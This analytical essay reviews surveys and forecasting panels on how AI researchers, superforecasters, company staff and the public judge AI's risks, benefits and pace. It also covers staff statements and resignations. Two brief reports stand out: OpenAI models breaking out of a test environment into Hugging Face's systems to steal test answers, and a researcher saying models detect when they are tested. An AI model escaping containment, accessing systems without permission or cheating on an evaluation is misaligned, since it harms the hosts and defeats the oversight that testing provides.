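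The method, latent profile analysis, uses people's ratings on several questions and assumes that the sample is a mixture of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. The researchers choose a number of groups, and a computer finds the group sizes and typical answers that would make the actual responses most likely. They repeat this with more groups until adding another no longer improves the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The researchers then name the groups themselves, based on the typical answers.

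No scientist can be placed in a group with certainty. For example, a scientist might give answers that are three times as common in the ambivalent group, which sees both high risks and high benefits, as in the positive group. The ambivalent group is also about twice as large. If these were the only two groups, the odds that the scientist was ambivalent would be about six to one, or 86%.

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
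|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

"Ambiguous" presumably means people with no clear leaning. Only about five scientists were indifferent, but people who don't care about AI's effects are unlikely to answer a survey about them.

Scientists were about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent. If the sceptical group consists of people who see high risks and low benefits, combining the groups gives about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public who saw high risks. About 62% of scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26% of the public. On this reading, scientists are more optimistic because they see greater benefits, while seeing about as much risk as the public.

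The other two surveys had partly similar results. In the Pew survey, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 55% of each group about biased decisions. In the UCL survey, researchers and the British public chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Job losses were the big exception, with only 25% of the Pew experts highly concerned about them, compared with 56% of the public.

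Many of the experts share the public's fears, which makes it harder to explain their optimism by saying they know those fears are mistaken. The surveys are consistent with two other explanations: the experts may know more about what AI can do, or they may be the people most likely to benefit from it.

The groups also help explain why surveys find such different shares of optimists. Only 21% of these scientists were in the positive group, but 54% of the UCL respondents said that AI has more benefits than risks. An ambivalent scientist who has to choose one answer might well choose that one. If the two samples had the same mix of opinions, about half of the ambivalent and ambiguous scientists would have to choose it to reach 54%. The ambivalent scientists also resemble the net optimists in the AI Impacts survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, although nobody has asked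 the same scientists both sets of questions.

Latent profile analysis will divide a sample into groups even if opinions vary smoothly, much as one could sort people into short, medium and tall. Two scientists with almost identical answers can then get different labels. The percentages are a useful summary of the scientists' answers, but they don't prove that there are five distinct kinds of scientist.

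#### Politics, deference and news

Bao, Calice and Brossard also tested whether a scientist's group was related to political ideology, news use and deference to scientific authority, roughly the belief that scientists know best and should decide about their own work. O'Donovan and colleagues mention these tests but not their results, so their account doesn't show whether, for example, conservative scientists are more positive than liberal ones.

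There are good reasons to measure researchers' politics, deference to scientific authority and news reading. Someone with left-wing politics might distrust large companies and so prefer to work at a university. A survey would then find that academics trust companies less, even if working at a university had no effect on their trust. Deference to scientific authority could have a similar influence, because a researcher who thinks scientists should be left to decide may see less danger in what they are building. A link between worry and reading about AI disasters is harder to interpret, because the stories could make scientists worried or worried scientists might look for them.

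Among the American public, party makes only a modest difference to views on regulation. In the Pew survey, 64% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far. If scientists were divided the same way, and the share of Democrats were 20 points higher at universities than at companies, party alone would make this worry about two points more common at universities. Scientists may be more or less divided than the public, and trust in companies may divide them more than regulation does.

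The study is less suited to comparing employers. It sampled corresponding authors from Web of Science, a database of academic journals, and company researchers often publish elsewhere. This is one reason the UCL team used arXiv instead.

### Whether to slow down

Sandle reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The original study is hard to trace, so its sample, exact wording and subgroup results are missing.

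Earlier surveys found widely varied views on the pace of AI. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were split over whether slower or faster progress would make them more optimistic. In the UCL survey the following summer, about four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% supported it, according to Tech Brew. But in a poll of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, The Decoder reported.

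In the same poll, 82% thought that if private companies developed AGI, it should be under public control. At least half of the members must therefore have both opposed a pause and supported public control, assuming they all answered both questions, so those who opposed a pause were not necessarily relaxed about AI. Most members also thought that making current systems larger was unlikely to produce AGI, which would give them less reason to want a pause, however dangerous they thought AGI would be.

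People can expect good results from AI and still want more control over it. Of the Pew experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, and 56% worried more about too little regulation than too much, so at least 12% held both views. The 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) both agreed that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" and asked for tools to pace its development.

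People's views on a slowdown probably also depend on how it would affect their own work. A university researcher could lose grants and years of work in a pause on AI research, but would lose much less from a slowdown at a few large companies and might even catch up. University researchers could therefore oppose the pause and favour the company slowdown without being any more worried about AI. Company staff have different interests, since a slowdown limited to frontier models would mainly affect their own employers. A survey that asked the same people about both proposals, and recorded where they worked, could show how far these interests affect their answers.

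## Forecasting panels that ask for both attitudes and probabilities

Most surveys of AI researchers ask for either attitudes or probabilities, and nobody checks later whose forecasts came true. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked the same panel for both and has scored some participants' forecasts against events. Its studies also include superforecasters, so it can test whether skill at prediction and knowledge of AI are associated with different views.

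### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written explanations that improved other people's forecasts, so participants had a reason to share what they knew.

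The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger and colleagues found that this gap barely narrowed over the four months. It also did not close later among the 22 people in the institute's adversarial collaboration. This suggests that the groups disagreed less about the facts than about how to use them to predict an unprecedented event.

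### Who was more accurate

When the institute reviewed the forecasts' accuracy in *What did forecasters get right and wrong…*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

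| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts, who were also the more worried group, came closer on all four questions. This is some of the best evidence that knowing about AI helps people predict it.

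Across all subjects, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and about two-thirds of people usually fall within one standard deviation of the average.)

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

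In both cases, specialists expected more from the technology in their own field. They were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better record on AI may reflect knowledge, but if a field attracts people with high hopes for its technology, they will also look well informed whenever that technology advances quickly.

#### Accuracy and worry

The institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero.

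This result can't rule out a weak link. With 169 participants, a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction could go unnoticed, and 38 questions measure a person's skill imprecisely, which makes any real link look weaker. The score also combined AI with unrelated subjects such as nuclear weapons. A score based only on AI might have favoured the more worried participants, since the experts did better on the AI questions. But there were only four of those questions, all about how fast AI would improve, so the score would be little help in judging whether powerful AI would be dangerous.

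Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public by a wide margin. On average, though, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. Short-range forecasting skill is therefore a real form of expertise, but we can't yet use it to judge whose estimate of extinction risk deserves more trust.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

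In June 2025 the institute started a larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one, 76 were computer scientists, 76 were industry staff, 68 were economists and 119 were policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

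The experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the most accurate forecasters can win prizes. Half of the experts spent at least 44 minutes on a typical survey. Careless answers are therefore less likely than in a one-off poll, and the prizes give the experts a reason to report what they expect rather than what they would like others to believe.

Only 20 of the experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Industry staff were the hardest to recruit. Of the 1,640 on the team's list, 57 (3.5%) took part, compared with 11% of the listed policy researchers. (The industry total later rose to 76 because the team reclassified people by their current job and added others whom participants had recommended.) People at the leading AI developers made up 18% of those originally invited but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of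 those invited and 28% of respondents.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for these imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. This barely changed the main results, but it roughly doubled the influence of the few staff from leading companies who answered, and they may not be typical of their colleagues.

#### Differences between the expert groups

The four groups of experts made very similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts clearly related to the pace of AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. They say this is similar to what chance would produce, and that it casts doubt on the popular idea that company staff expect faster progress and economists slower.

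Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results, so 32 is somewhat more than expected. But the comparisons aren't independent, because the same people answered all the questions. If a few unusually bullish engineers happened to join, they could affect dozens of comparisons at once.

The larger problem is that each comparison would usually miss a modest gap between company staff and academics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 57 industry staff and 63 computer scientists among its respondents. With groups of this size, the real gap would have to be about half a standard deviation for a comparison to detect it four times out of five. The gap between experts and the public on how much Americans will use AI at work was roughly that large. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%.

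Rough calculations from all 408 comparisons suggest that any general difference between industry staff and the other experts is small. If industry staff really expected faster progress than each of the other three groups by a quarter of a standard deviation on every question, about 70 of the comparisons should have been significant. The team found 32, which is about what a gap half that size would have produced.

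They also concern the speed of progress, not whether it will turn out well. On a question about attitudes, industry staff and computer scientists would have to differ by about 25 percentage points for a single wave to detect the difference reliably. The 20 people at the five leading companies would have to differ from everyone else by more than 30 points. These 20 have the most money at stake and are closest to deployment, so LEAP is a poor test of incentives and distance among the experts they should affect most.

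#### Superforecasters catching up

In the first three waves, superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% of the forecasts and more on 4%. One of the largest gaps was over the share of American ride-hailing trips that would be in driverless cars by 2030. The median expert forecast 20% and the median superforecaster 8%.

Superforecasters had moved closer to the experts by spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the panel's first and eighth waves, participants estimated how AI would compare with past inventions by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The average expert's estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. In wave 8, superforecasters expected AI to do eight-hour programming tasks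 reliably by 2028, two years sooner than the experts did.

The change suggests that part of forecasting skill is changing one's mind when events contradict a forecast. The superforecasters' very low 2022 estimates of extinction risk may therefore no longer reflect their views. However, the scale measures how much people expect AI to change society, so someone can raise their estimate without becoming more optimistic or pessimistic.

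### The dispute over the 23% figure

The best-known result of LEAP's first wave was originally misreported. The working paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But the team had described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each was.

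An expected share of votes differs from a probability. One expert might be sure that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will therefore choose "rapid". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and expect that otherwise nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, although the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid" and the second sees a 23% chance. The second expert could also answer 0%, because that is the most likely share.

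The team asked about votes because no official measure will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid". The panel's own judgement lets the organisers score the forecasts and pay for accurate ones. If everyone agreed in 2030 on which description fitted best, the average expected share of votes for a description would also equal its probability. But people already disagree about what today's AI can do, so a unanimous vote is unlikely.

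By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its paper and its public announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Comments on the announcement credit the blogger titotal with explaining the error in detail. The revised text says the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

Critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario assumed considerable progress, including AI that could do about half of all freelance software jobs lasting a day. Participants who expected less had no lower option. One of the paper's authors replied that participants were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That reading is fair, but it makes the 28% hard to interpret, because the figure combines people who expected useful assistants with people who expected almost no improvement.

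A later LEAP question avoided the main error by asking for a probability, although it also depended on a vote. In wave 8, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%.

### Optimistic attitudes and forecasts of harm

LEAP has asked the same panel, a few weeks apart, for an overall attitude and for probabilities of disaster. In wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, participants said whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June, included a question about the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

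| Group | Share expecting a positive effect (wave 8) | Median chance of a major harm event by 2050 (wave 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 57.5% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 70% |
| Public | 42.0% | 35% |

Of the three groups, superforecasters were the most likely to expect AI to have a positive effect and also gave the highest probability of a major harm event, while the public was lowest on both. One explanation is that both answers depend on how widely people think AI will be used. Someone who expects AI to run hospitals and power grids can foresee large benefits and also many opportunities for a serious accident. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only three groups, and it may not hold for individuals.

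The experts' attitudes closely match those in Pew's 2024 survey, where 56% of experts expected a positive effect on the country over 20 years. The public's answers don't match, since only 17% of Pew's public sample expected a positive effect. Opinion may have shifted since then. Another possible reason is that LEAP's public sample consists mostly of people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, and they may be more interested in technology than other Americans of the same age, education and party.

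#### What linking the answers would show

The institute reports the results of waves 8 and 9 separately for each question, so readers can't tell what the people who expected a positive effect in wave 8 forecast in wave 9. The team could link the answers, because it has already matched 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both wave 1 and wave 8.

Even without linking each person's answers across the two waves, the published figures show that some people must combine optimism with a high forecast of harm. At least half of the experts gave a major harm event a chance of 62% or more, and 57.5% expected a positive overall effect. If the same people answered both waves, at least 7.5% of the experts held both views. The same calculation gives at least 20% for superforecasters.

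The true overlap could be much larger. Experts in Wave 9 also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Their median estimate was 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In an example with 100 experts, 58 expect a positive effect and 50 give a catastrophe at least a 5% chance. If attitudes matched forecasts as closely as possible, all 42 of the other experts would be among those 50, along with only eight optimists. If attitudes and forecasts were unrelated, about 29 of the 58 optimists would be among them, which would fit the published results equally well.

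Linking the answers would therefore test whether self-described optimists give lower probabilities of catastrophe, which neither the AI Impacts surveys nor the UCL survey could do. It could also show whether experts with the same forecasts have different attitudes depending on where they work. If industry staff and academics gave the same probability of catastrophe, but industry staff were more likely to call AI's effect positive, the two groups would differ in how they weigh risks against benefits rather than in what they expect to happen. With fewer than 80 industry staff, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

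#### Why expecting serious harm can go with optimism

The threshold for a major harm event is low compared with everything else AI might do by 2050. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, yet most people think aviation does more good than harm. Participants most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Such an event would be terrible for the people affected, but it need not outweigh decades of benefits across a whole country.

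The same panel expects some of those benefits to be very large. In wave 10, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median forecast for combined deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 was 1.65 million if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 500,000 if it progressed rapidly. By these forecasts, rapid progress would save more than a million lives in that year.

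A forecast of catastrophe is harder to reconcile with optimism. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the extra eight percentage points amount to about 65 million expected deaths. The gains against the three diseases would save just over a million lives a year, so they would take more than 50 years to offset those deaths.

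This comparison is only an illustration, because it combines medians from separate questions and leaves out many other benefits. For example, the experts expected Americans to live to an average of 95 in 2100 after rapid progress and 85 after slow progress. Counting those extra years could make rapid progress look better on balance. The comparison still shows that an expert who takes a 10% risk of catastrophe seriously needs to expect enormous benefits to be an optimist, while an expert who expects a major harm event can be an optimist without expecting benefits that large.

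The attitude question also covered only the United States and the next 20 years, so someone could answer it positively and still expect a dangerous half-century afterwards. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. The same experts forecast longer lives and faster economic growth but expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat, so their answers could also depend on what they took "positive" to mean.

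### Whether worried people forecast AI well

The participants in the 2025 AI Digest survey were unusually worried. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, recruited the 421 participants mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyse the results, reports that three-quarters put the chance of high-level machine intelligence leading to extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Half expected that level of AI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the corresponding date in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

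The participants forecast where various measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
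| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The very worried participants forecast AI's abilities well, overestimating progress on only one of the five tests. Most researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey blamed other people's worry about AI on misunderstanding, but these participants understood the research well enough to predict its results a year ahead.

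The forecasters were less accurate about events outside the laboratory. They expected about half the revenue that the companies earned, and more than three times the actual level of public concern, perhaps because they assumed that other people would soon share their worries. But they didn't exaggerate every danger. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which they had given only a 30% chance.

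Epoch AI found that participants who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. It did not publish the same comparison for more and less worried participants, so the survey shows that worried people can forecast well, but not that they tend to forecast better than less worried people. Forecasting the next 12 months also depends heavily on extending recent trends, which requires no theory about how AI could become dangerous.

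#### Company leaders and other fast forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a LEAP participant who writes about advanced AI, compared a wider range of predictions with events up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. The median LEAP expert had expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026. The largest miss was in mathematics, where AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had not expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054.

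The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Todd judged that they had come closer than most. He thought it would have worked well to assume that developments promised within six months would take six to 18 months. Company leaders have an incentive to predict fast progress because it attracts customers and investors, but a forecast that serves someone's interests can still be fairly accurate. However, Todd chose the predictions himself and scored them informally, and executives' public statements are often vague enough to allow a generous reading.

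Most LEAP participants underestimated the pace of AI progress, but some very worried forecasters have overestimated it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence in 2027, with a serious risk that humans would lose control. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%.

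In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. In September the institute asked four leading models about the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Their median forecast was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than twice the LEAP experts' estimates for each date. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models have no shares or grants, but companies with their own interests trained them on human writing about AI.

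## What employees of frontier AI companies say and do

Only 20 members of the LEAP panel worked at a leading AI company, too few to show whether money and closeness to products make people optimistic. Other evidence about company staff comes from an internal survey at Anthropic, a public statement with more than a thousand signatures, and several widely reported resignations. If optimism simply followed financial incentives, company staff should be the most optimistic people in the field, because many own shares that could make them rich if AI succeeds.

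Owning shares gives employees more incentive to hold some beliefs than others, though. The shares pay off if AI becomes powerful and customers buy it, so employees have a financial incentive to expect rapid progress and to say so. An employee who thinks the risk of catastrophe is high has a reason to keep quiet about it, and perhaps to avoid thinking about it, but the shares are worth the same whether that employee privately puts the risk at 1% or 20%.

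### Anthropic's survey of its staff

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and a sample of American adults mostly the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI that way.

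The staff sample consisted of 1,334 people from all departments, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. They answered between 9 and 12 August. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an online panel at about the same time.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts the company's headcount in late November at more than 5,000. The 1,334 respondents were about a quarter of that, and probably a somewhat larger share of the staff in August, when the company was smaller. The other employees may have had different views, but they are unlikely to close the gap with the public. If the company had 5,000 staff, the company-wide figure could be as low as 39% only if about one in five of those who didn't respond expected a Nobel-level discovery.

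| Question | Anthropic staff | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Average share of own work that AI could do by 2030 | 75% | 28% |
| AI could do at least 80% of own work by 2030 | over half | 5% |
| AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 17.1% | 5.4% |

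Among the public, only people with jobs received the questions about work, and only those who used AI at work received the one about time. The team calculated economic growth by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy, so nobody forecast it directly. At 17.1% a year, the American economy would double in about four and a half years, compared with 13 years at 5.4%.

Members of the public could answer "don't know". Staff did not have that option, though they could skip a question. Depending on the question, 12% to 21% of the public chose "don't know", and the team left them out of its percentages. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%.

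When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in the second half of September, the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%. By then OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The public may have moved towards the staff's view because it learned more about what AI could do, but warnings from AI researchers were also in the news that month and could have had the same effect.

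#### Why staff expect more

Employees and the public had similar views of what AI could already do. This is some evidence that the employees weren't simply promoting their product, since a promoter would be inclined to exaggerate its present abilities too. But a promoter might exaggerate only the forecasts, because people can check claims about the present immediately but must wait years to check a forecast for 2030.

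The research team thinks that staff expect more because they have experienced AI differently. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents inside Anthropic were logging six times as many working hours as the employees. Employees who see this every day have information that most people lack.

Selection could produce the same gap, because a person who expected AI progress to stall would have had little reason to join Anthropic. Incentives could too, since fast progress would make the employees' shares more valuable. To separate these explanations, the survey would need to compare employees who use AI a lot with those who use it less, or new recruits with long-time employees.

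#### Powerful AI and good results

The survey covered AI's abilities, how quickly employers will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save and whether displaced workers will find new jobs. It left out extinction, loss of control and any overall judgment of AI, so these answers don't show whether staff expect AI to turn out well.

The question on unemployment came closest to asking about bad results. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong among staff and the public. DoNews' *Anthropic员工预测2030年AI将承担80%以上工作* (2026), an automatically generated news item, reports that staff forecast American unemployment of more than 12% in 2030, while the public forecast 8%.

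On these figures, Anthropic's employees expect both a bigger boom and more people out of work. They did not expect displaced workers to find new jobs easily, which suggests that owning shares does not make them optimistic about every effect of AI. The AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about advanced AI showed a similar mix of hope and worry.

### The statement on pacing AI

On 28 July 2026 employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the statement, the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

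The request is modest because it doesn't call on anyone to slow down now and gives no probability of disaster. The signatories wanted the option of a pause, but Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

#### Who signed

An early version of *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatories. The number passed 1,200 within a day and later reached 1,386. The 20 early signatories the organisers displayed most prominently came from five employers.

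| Employer | Signatories among the 20 | Most senior |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | Chief executive, chief science officer and three other co-founders |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 4 | Chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation | 4 | Chief scientist and chief research officer |
| Meta | 3 | Chief scientist of Meta AI |
| Thinking Machines | 1 | Chief scientist |

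Twelve of the 20 were co-founders, chief officers or vice-presidents. The 20 are a poor guide to the full list, because the organisers had an obvious reason to put famous people first, but they show that concern about losing control of AI isn't confined to junior staff or to one company. The twelve senior signatories probably have some of the largest financial stakes in the industry, so if people simply followed their financial interests, they should have been the least willing to sign.

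The share of employees who signed is harder to estimate. Even if all 1,386 signatories had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up less than 28% of a staff of 5,000. If two in five worked there, as among the 20 prominent names, about 550 people, or 11% of the staff, would have signed. At Google and Meta, the share would depend on which employees one counts, since most of them don't build AI models.

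#### People who did not sign

A signature is good evidence that someone accepts a statement, but a missing signature is weak evidence that someone rejects it. Two companies with 1,000 employees each could both have 100 signatories even if serious worry about AI were four times as common at the second. For example, 200 employees might be worried at the first company and half of them sign, while 800 are worried at the second and one in eight signs.

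Some employees will have disagreed with the statement, others won't have seen it or don't sign public letters, and some could have thought it too weak. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI, which goes much further than asking for tools to pace it.

Once Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders had signed, a junior colleague risked little by signing too and may even have felt some pressure to do so. Signing would have taken more courage at a company whose leaders had stayed silent, and would be better evidence of strong concern.

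The signatories' comments show how much their views varied. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down "to survive". Stephanie Chan of Google worried that AI would advance faster than societies and states could adapt. Matthew Rahtz, also of Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI could do and still found the recent pace "a shock". A researcher who thinks extinction is likely and one who mainly fears social disruption could both sign honestly, so the number of signatures can't be used as a forecast.

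The number of signatures may have been increased by a recent event. Before the statement came out, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, according to Axios. A pause slows a company down in a race with its rivals, so it is better evidence of real concern than a signature. But it is evidence about the company's leaders, who may also have been protecting its reputation.

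### People who changed jobs

Comparing when someone's view changed with when they changed jobs helps to show whether their view led to the move or the move influenced their view. The table compares these dates for four well-known departures.

| Person | Change of job | Change of view |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google in 2023 | Shortly before he left |
| Yann LeCun | Left Meta around the end of 2025 | None; sceptical of catastrophe before and after |
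| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic in September 2026 | No clear date, but before he left |
| David Robinson | Left OpenAI by early October 2026 | No clear date; his criticism became public when he left |

#### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton announced his departure from Google in May 2023, at age 75. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He said the progress of AI models had recently changed his mind, so he became more worried while Google was still paying him.

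Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His case is evidence that a job can discourage people from voicing criticism, but not that it prevents them from becoming worried. He was also well past the usual retirement age, so he had less to lose by leaving than a younger researcher would have had.

#### Jacob Coxon

Coxon, who worked on training new models, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

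Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He had been there for four months, and employees receive their first shares after six, as he explained in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If he had stayed until early November, he would have owned shares about two weeks before the company listed on the stock market on 19 November. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day.

Coxon is unlikely to have been trying to raise the value of shares he had just given up. He also criticised OpenAI even though he still owned shares in it and so had an interest in the industry's success.

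It is less clear when his view changed. Coxon told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of competitive pressure and models that were becoming harder to monitor. He said it was "a daily fact" of the work that models detected when they were being tested. These reasons suggest that working close to the technology increased his concern, but he may already have been worried when he joined, since Anthropic has a reputation for caution and some people go there because they are worried.

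#### David Robinson

Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken" when he left, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

Someone in Robinson's job would know a lot about how OpenAI handled risks, so the criticism deserves attention. But it was about how the company was run, and a person can think a company is badly managed without expecting a catastrophe. The criticism doesn't show whether Robinson's forecasts had changed.

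#### Yann LeCun

LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start his own company. He argued against fears of an AI takeover for years at Meta and kept the same view after leaving. If his scepticism had been mainly due to his salary, it should have weakened once the salary stopped.

LeCun's case is an imperfect test because he didn't leave the industry. He thinks that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can't lead to human-level intelligence, and his new company is pursuing a different approach. Doubts about the leading models could help it attract investors. The same doubts were awkward at Meta, which was spending heavily on such models.

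#### What four cases can show

Journalists write about people who leave with a warning. An employee who gradually becomes less worried has no reason to resign, and a pessimist who joins an AI company and calms down rarely announces it. Even at Anthropic, very few people spoke out at the time of Coxon's resignation. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) counted three researchers, or fewer than one in 1,500 employees if the company had about 5,000.

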